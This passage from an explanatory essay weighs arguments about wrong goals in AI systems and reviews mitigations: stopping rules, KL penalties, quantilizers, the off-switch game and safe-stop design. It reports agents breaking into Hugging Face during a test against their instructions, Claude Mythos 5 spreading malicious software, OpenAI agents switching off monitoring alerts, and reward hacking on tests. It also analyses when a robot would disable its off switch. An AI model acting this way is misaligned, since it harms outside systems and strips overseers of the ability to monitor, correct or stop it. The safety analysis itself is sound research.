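Pope concludes that forecasts about AI should not refer to evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. The objection is fair, but Pope's account still leaves the analogy much too weak to be the main support for Soares's argument. His account weakens the point about free parameters less, because that point would hold even if humans had never evolved.

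Pope thinks sudden gains are possible, for example once AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do, but he expects alignment techniques to survive most of them. In support, he lists eight techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as more efficient ways to train and run models. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs of technique and advance. These are predictions, not experimental results. Most of the advances also made the same kind of model cheaper or somewhat better, while a system that could do original research on its own would be a larger change.

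### Knowing what people want

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, contrary to Soares, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. In his view, human values are relatively simple to represent, and people write about them constantly, so a language model learns them from ordinary text. He thinks it is much harder to learn to act effectively over long periods in a complicated world.

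Millidge is probably right about knowledge of values, but a system can know what people want without acting on it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was off limits and joined in anyway. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same distinction, arguing that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Neural network training favours simple solutions, and the paper argues that this helps a system keep acting intelligently in new situations more than it helps the system keep acting in line with human values.

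*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the whole dispute, attributes part of it to different assumptions about how closely people supervise AI systems. While people watch and correct a system, it gets feedback on both its goals and its beliefs. When it works alone for a long time, it still gets feedback on its beliefs from the world, but nobody corrects its goals. On this account, Pope and Millidge's arguments are stronger for closely supervised assistants, and Soares's are stronger for agents that run for days unchecked. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

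### Wrong goals that spoil performance

Soares's argument assumes that a system with a very wrong goal can still perform well. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that outside games, a wrong goal often ruins performance. One image classifier learned from its training photographs to treat tumours pictured with a ruler as malignant. It detected rulers reliably but was bad at detecting cancer in more varied photographs. Hadshar concludes that if wrong goals come with poor performance, developers are unlikely to deploy a system with a very wrong goal.

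The same reasoning applies to a reward that is wrong from the start. Hadshar argues that the error can cause large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough that people still use the system where the stakes are high, and the system then departs drastically from what they wanted. These conditions are hard to meet together, and in 2023 Hadshar knew of no catastrophic case of specification gaming and no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization.

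Wrong goals can pass this filter when the test has the same flaw as the goal. Hadshar describes a health screening system, in use in 2019, that predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because of unequal access to care, less money went to treating Black patients, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Checking how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

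The filter also works only if the system does no harm before deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Hadshar's argument is therefore a good reason to expect fewer crude goal failures in products, but a weaker reason to expect fewer subtle failures, or fewer failures during testing.

### Splitting errors into two parts

AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that their behaviour fits less well with any single goal. If he is right, advanced AI systems will cause accidents more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested a version of this idea. Most of the work took place in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

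They give a model the same task many times and split its error in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions, divided by the total error summed over the same questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its average answer is almost right and its mistakes are scattered.

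The table applies the split to a question with four possible answers. It uses the squared-error version, but the researchers tried several versions and got similar results.

| What the model does each time | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Gives every answer a probability of 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
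| Is right 90% of the time, otherwise guesses among the wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |

Only the model that always picks the same wrong answer behaves as if it had a wrong goal. The model that gives every answer a 25% probability is completely uncertain, yet its error-incoherence is also 0%. Pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 50%, and the best model has by far the highest.

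Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the measured scatter in those answers reflects both sensitivity to the prompt and chance.

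### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held across the tasks and models they measured.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

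This shows that length predicts inconsistency even when the question stays the same, but not that longer reasoning causes it. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already become confused. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that take a long argument to defend, so longer attempts reach a wider range of answers. When the researchers allowed models to reason more, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, although it should have risen if length itself were the cause.

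Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging eight answers, for example, would cut a variance of 0.08 to 0.01 but would not help a model that always makes the same mistake. They note that averaging works poorly for agents, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

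### Mixed results for larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models or less so, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest general knowledge questions as size increased. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

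Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimization procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps by itself, starting each step where the previous one ended. Larger models came closer to the target overall, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

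The experiment could hardly have produced a competent model with the wrong goal, because the training examples all pointed to one correct target and the test kept that target. In CoinRun, by contrast, a second goal fit the agent's training equally well. The result would count against Soares if it held for AI systems in general, but this experiment can't show that it does.

The remaining evidence is Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

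The people ranking coherence had to consider both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. An entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. For example, a company with many products has more goals than a thermostat, but it does not necessarily work against itself, and it can change the world far more. The survey measures opinions about a vague word, so it adds little to the experiments.

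### A share is not an amount

Even a clear rise in error-incoherence would not mean that a model had become more erratic. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the share from variance rises from 30% to 80%. The consistent error falls from 0.28 to 0.02 and the variable error from 0.12 to 0.08, so both kinds shrink even though most of the remaining error is variable.

This large drop in consistent error is good news if the error came from a wrong goal. But the model may still be coherent enough to do harm. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, but it errs so rarely that it could carry out long and difficult plans.

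For a task with a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If a model passes a fraction q of its attempts, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)², and its variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals q. A model that never passes therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%. With many tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the model often fails.

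On this kind of task, the measure partly reflects a model's ability. A model too weak to pass a test fails it every time, which looks the same as consistently pursuing a different goal. RobertM makes this objection to the experiment with the small optimizers. The smallest ones had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, rather than because they had the wrong goal.

### The word "incoherence" and the reply

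RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent too muddled to pursue a goal. The study measures only whether errors differ between attempts, so even a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the results lean towards larger models being more consistent. The Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions, and RobertM regards the upward slopes in incoherence for Qwen3 as noise. RobertM considers it unjustified to draw conclusions about superintelligent systems from trends in such small models, whichever way the trends point.

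The research team replied under the criticism and accepted part of it. They agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially in superintelligent systems. The revised paper by Hägele and colleagues now uses "error-incoherence", and its summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

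The reply also acknowledged that the study did not examine whether the errors within a single attempt were consistent with each other. This matters for comparing goal failures with capability failures, because an agent can skilfully pursue a wrong goal for hours in one attempt and behave well in the next, and the measure would count most of its error as variance.

Anthropic's test without a permitted solution shows how large the difference can be. Claude Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of attempts, and the two newer models did so in about 30%. If we treat this as one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is 20% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the newer models. The newer models are safer because they do harm less often, but a break-in takes them as much skill as it would if they did it every time.

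One commenter under RobertM's post defended the study on this point. The commenter argued that a capable system that chose a new goal at random for each attempt would need to keep track of its choice, and if it lost track, it would choose again and act incoherently. Inconsistency between attempts would therefore be some evidence against a skilled system with a wrong goal. This may be true of systems with poor memory, but a language-model agent usually has a written record of its work so far, which can keep it pursuing the same goal until the attempt ends.

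Another commenter noted that randomness can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would look inconsistent from game to game. This would matter if researchers applied the measure to negotiation, security or other settings where being predictable is a weakness, but it doesn't affect questions with one right answer.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each word or action leads to a new state, from which the model produces the next one. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems steadily optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replies that systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, yet training produces them. This reply is convincing because developers put great effort into training models to finish long tasks,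 rather than picking systems at random.

### When the target is wrong

The study measures error against a target that the researchers considered correct, such as the right answer or a set of software tests. A model that passed the tests by cheating would have no error, so the measure cannot detect the kind of reward hacking that occurred in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol or in OpenAI's cyberattack test.

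Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the intended one. The first gap and the variance may both shrink toward zero as models become more capable. The second gap comes from the people who wrote the objective, so a more capable model does not remove it.

Suppose the training objective is off by 0.1 and the model has no other bias. This adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its error. If the variance is 0.24, the wrong objective accounts for 4% of the total error. If training improves the model until the variance is 0.001, the wrong objective accounts for 91%, although it still adds only 0.01.

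This is why the researchers conclude that work on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. They are less worried about goals that nobody trained for. They expect failures like an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, which leads to a meltdown. Although they make the leading case for inconsistent failures, they still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that their developers did train for.

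### Longer tasks

The evidence from newer models is mainly the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the time horizon grew roughly fiftyfold in under two and a half years.

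Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from. It then has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps. To get through fifty times as many with the same probability, it has to cut the chance of such an error to about 0.02% per step. The real figures depend on the size of the steps and on how errors cluster, but no agent could get through that many more steps while remaining as erratic as before.

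This is consistent with the finding about longer reasoning. An agent can become far more reliable on tasks of every length while its errors remain less consistent on the longest tasks than on the shortest. People also tend to give better agents longer tasks, so they may keep seeing inconsistent failures at the limit of what the agents can do.

An agent that is reliable over many steps can pursue a wrong goal as effectively as a right one. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps and any error makes it fail. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would complete the plan about once in 23,000 attempts, while an agent with a 0.02% error rate would complete it 82% of the time. Inconsistency therefore gives some protection against long harmful plans, and developers remove that protection when they make agents reliable enough to finish long useful tasks.

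## Limiting the harm a wrong goal can do

Reliable agents need other safeguards against a wrong goal. Training on more varied data and regularly revising the proxy make a wrong goal less likely. Other methods limit how far a system can pursue its goal, in case the goal is still wrong. Each of these limits depends on something people can trust more than the goal, such as a record of ordinary behaviour or a person's judgment, and each reduces performance to some degree.

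### Stopping before the damage

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop optimizing a proxy without measuring the true reward during optimization. They represent each policy, or rule for choosing actions, as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the farther its point lies in that direction.

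A walker in a fenced field wants to go in the true direction but has a compass that shows only the proxy direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, each step in the proxy direction helps. At the fence, the walker can go further in the proxy direction only by following the fence, which may lead away from the true direction.

Suppose the proxy points east, the true reward points 30 degrees south of east, and the fence forces the walker to move 70 degrees north of east. Each metre along the fence raises the proxy by cos 70°, or about 0.34, but changes the true reward by cos 100°, or about −0.17.

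The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimization should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible proxy gain.

If θ is 30 degrees, the walker stops at the fence because the gain along it, 0.34, is less than sin θ, which is 0.5. The rule works because a path at an angle φ to the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, and it can lose true reward once that sum passes 90 degrees.

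Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. They measured the fall from its highest point, so the true reward did not necessarily end below the baseline in these experiments.

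The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it can stop too early. If the walker's true direction were 30 degrees north of east, the rule would stop the walker at the fence even though each metre along it would gain 0.77. The loss tends to be smaller when θ is small.

The guarantee fails if θ is too low, and in the worst case the result is as bad as optimizing without any limit. Experts could estimate θ by judging a sample of behaviour, so the rule still requires learning something about the true objective. It also requires the frequencies of all the actions, which are easy to calculate in a small grid, but estimating them in a larger world takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

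*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that the safety benefit of making agents optimize less strongly in general would justify weakening their planning on every task. A narrower option is to reward an agent during training only for outcomes within a short horizon, which gives it less reason to learn an exploit that takes many steps to set up. The paper cites experiments in which this method, combined with an overseer's approval of individual steps, avoided such exploits in language-model agents, including an exploit in a programming task. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that the Goodhart effect was less severe in short-sighted agents. However, an agent trained this way can't discover a good long-term strategy by trial and error unless its overseer recognizes the early steps as good.

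### Keeping a model close to its starting point

The KL penalty that kept GPT-2's text fluent also limits optimization. A reward model is usually most accurate on answers like those in its training data, so developers penalize a language model for moving away from the model that wrote those answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error.

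The KL penalty works if the error in the proxy reward is light-tailed and independent of the true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best model under the penalty reaches higher and higher true value as developers relax the penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some models can have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the original model, but no more true value than the original.

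This is possible because KL divergence averages over all answers, so a model can make a very rare answer far more common while adding little to the KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5), so that one answer in 10 billion has an error above 10,000. A model that raises this frequency to one in 1,000 increases its average proxy reward by about 17, but its KL divergence is only about 0.015 if it keeps the relative frequencies of the other answers the same. If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the same increase in reward would require a KL divergence of about 14.

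The theorem shows only that such models exist. Training may not find them, because ordinary reinforcement learning might never come across an answer that occurs once in 10 billion attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in two of the three tests. The third, Starling's scores for random strings, was ambiguous, but random strings are less realistic input than the chat model's texts. In a separate search for strings that Starling scored unusually highly, they found only modest gains, and the chat model would almost never write those strings.

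This is fairly reassuring about the tails of those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. The assumption of independence is the bigger problem. Suppose a proxy judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Strong enough selection will then favour mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, even though no error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of training on human feedback so far.

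A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Newer alternatives to the KL penalty

The penalty also restricts useful changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that limits on each token's probability can reduce reward hacking, but argues that they constrain the model too much and lower its performance. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answers, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

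Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing sharp peaks in the proxy instead of distance from the original model. If similar answers have similar true values, a proxy that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one. Their method steers training toward regions where a small change to the model barely changes the reward. In one test, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, using another language model as the judge. The true reward collapsed without the new penalty, as the model learned to exploit errors in the judge's scoring, but adding the penalty prevented the collapse and led to a better final true reward. The method also did better than a KL penalty across their other experiments.

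Sharp peaks resemble the thin spikes in the proofs by Cross and colleagues, but a proxy can also be wrong over a broad area, for instance by consistently giving higher scores to long answers. Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that their method prevents this second kind of error.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the KL penalty but used it to preserve a reference persona, the character a model adopts under a particular prompt. In their reinforcement learning test, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, while the model kept its gains in accuracy. The main experiments used models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems.

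*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning lies along one main direction in a model's parameters. It treats reward hacking as drift away from that direction, and its method keeps updates aligned with a trusted reference, which substantially delays hacking. The delay helps a developer who plans to stop training soon, but is less useful in a long training run. The method also requires obtaining a clean reference first.

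### Quantilizers

A KL penalty lets a model make a rare answer ten million times as common, as in the heavy-tailed example. A quantilizer instead limits how much more common any single action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarized her paper in *New paper* (2015).

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. It ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to its original weight. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of harm, including harm that nobody thought to measure,

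expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action.

Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely to cause one, so its chance of causing a disaster is at most 1 in 10. The chance is that high if the proxy ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%, because disastrous actions then make up a tenth of the actions the quantilizer chooses from. In the same situation, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action might cause a disaster every time.

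The table shows how the choice of q affects the guarantee. The second column gives the number of standard deviations by which the average proxy score exceeds that of an ordinary action, assuming scores are normally distributed. The remaining columns give the highest possible chance of disaster for three levels of ordinary risk.

| q | Average proxy score | Ordinary risk 1 in 100,000 | Ordinary risk 1 in 1,000 | Ordinary risk 1 in 50 |
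|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.7 to the average score but allows up to ten times as much harm. The guarantee becomes useless if ordinary actions are risky. If one in 50 actions is disastrous and q = 0.01, the formula limits harm to 2 units, but the worst possible outcome is only 1 unit. Disastrous actions could fill the entire top 1%.

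Ordinary actions can also be risky but worthwhile, such as surgery, which kills some patients but saves many more. A quantilizer with a poor proxy could multiply the deaths without preserving the benefit that justified the risk.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

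A language model can supply the base distribution a quantilizer needs. Best-of-n selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so choosing the best of 100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling partly answers this because it needs no further training, though it takes a lot of computation when q is very small. The limit is still only as good as the model's usual behaviour, so it would guarantee nothing for Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test that had no permitted solution.

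The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent picks from the top 1% at each of three steps, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely as it would be without this selection. This is a problem when steps are harmless separately but dangerous together. To limit the increase to a factor of 100, the agent would have to rank whole sequences, which requires a trusted distribution of complete plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

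Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three games with flawed rewards. In one, the designers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the proxy fell over. In all three games, quantilizers trained on human play did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

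Carey also proves that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the proxy can underestimate an action. Of the three games, only video pinball met this condition, and the quantilizers did not do especially well there. The practical case for choosing a quantilizer over simple imitation is therefore weaker than the mathematical one.

### Letting a person decide

A system that is unsure of its goal can also ask a person before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

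Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the person and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is real, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average, so a robot whose goal is to serve her should not disable its off switch.

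The table shows how this changes as the robot becomes more confident. The last column gives the person's error rate, in either direction, at which waiting no longer helps.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait for a person who is always right | Error rate at which waiting stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
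| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the robot is certain and sees nothing to gain by waiting. If it expects the person to make even an occasional mistake, it prefers to disable the switch. Suppose the robot is certain only because it trusts a wrong proxy, and the real odds are still 0.6 and 0.4. Waiting would be worth up to +6, but the robot acts and gets −2 on average.

The benefit also disappears if the person is unreliable. With the odds in the first row, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the person's error rate. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth −1, so the robot does better by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

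Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot chooses badly and does less useful work. In the model, this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that many researchers have found it hard to design agents that are both useful and willing to be shut down.

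Later work found more ways for the result to fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the robot may know that an alarming deletion is safe because there is a backup, while the person sees only the deletion. Giving the person more information can even make the robot defer less. If the robot can learn what the person wants in another way, it might also disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

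Clark cites related work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who showed that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. But a robot with a bad model would disobey for the same reason, and its confidence would not show whether its model was good.

A more basic limitation is that the robot's goal in the game is already to do what the person wants. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training required it to consider what its designers wanted, so it had no uncertainty about that. The game describes a system worth building but doesn't explain how to train one.

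*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that if agents care about human preferences, they would mind disobeying an explicit order, and cites an experiment in which agents kept working on their tasks unless someone also asked them to honour shutdown requests. It also sees a large gap between agents that sometimes disobey and agents so unconcerned that they cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this view, since some agents refused to join the attack but most ignored their instructions.

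### Designing a safe stop

An off switch helps only if stopping is better than continuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of stopping at 0 and measure other outcomes against it. If stopping were worth −30 in the example, an informed person would allow even the −20 action and so would never press the switch. Waiting for her decision would then be worth −2, the same as acting immediately.

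When people only suspect that a system has a wrong goal, they should stop it if

probability of a wrong goal × harm from continuing > cost of stopping.

Suppose stopping a coding agent wastes 1 unit of work, and letting it pursue a wrong goal would do 200 units of harm. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong goal is above 0.5%. At that threshold, about 199 of every 200 stops would be false alarms, so the company running the agent would need a quick way to check and restart it.

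In the earlier ventilator example, a stoppage did 60 units of harm and the wrong setting did 20, so stopping the ventilator would be a mistake even if the nurse were certain that the setting was wrong. If a hand-operated pump reduced the harm of a stoppage to 1 unit, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the nurse thought the probability of a wrong setting was above 5%.

Developers can make stopping less disruptive by deciding in advance what the system should do when it stops. Cutting the delivery robot's power might leave it in the middle of a road. A better design has it pull over, lock the parcel compartment and send its location to a person. An agent that moves records between databases could finish or undo any transfer in progress before it stops, so that it never leaves a customer's records split between them.

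The stop also has to work when the system doesn't cooperate. The OpenAI agents that switched off alerts could do so because they had access to the monitoring system. It is safer to put the monitor and the switch on machines that the agent can't change. Developers can also give the agent passwords that expire every hour unless a person or a separate program renews them. Many trains use the same principle, braking automatically if the driver lets go of a control. If the monitor breaks or loses contact with the agent, the agent loses access instead of continuing unwatched. However, this means a fault in the monitor can also interrupt useful work.

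Some systems, such as the flight controller of an unstable fighter aircraft, cannot be stopped safely during use. The aircraft's designers have to provide a fallback, such as a simpler controller that only keeps the aircraft level until the pilot takes over. The fallback should not be another copy of the same AI model, because the copy would probably have the same wrong goal. If no fallback would work, the designers have to find any wrong goal before the aircraft takes off.

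A system can also become impossible to stop safely while it is running. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the 15 outside systems that had installed it. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a person's approval before the system takes actions that can't be reversed, such as publishing software or sending money. Requiring approval slows the agent down, and it protects people only if the reviewer can recognize a harmful action. A reviewer might have approved GPT-6 Astra's weak safety research without seeing any reason to stop the model.
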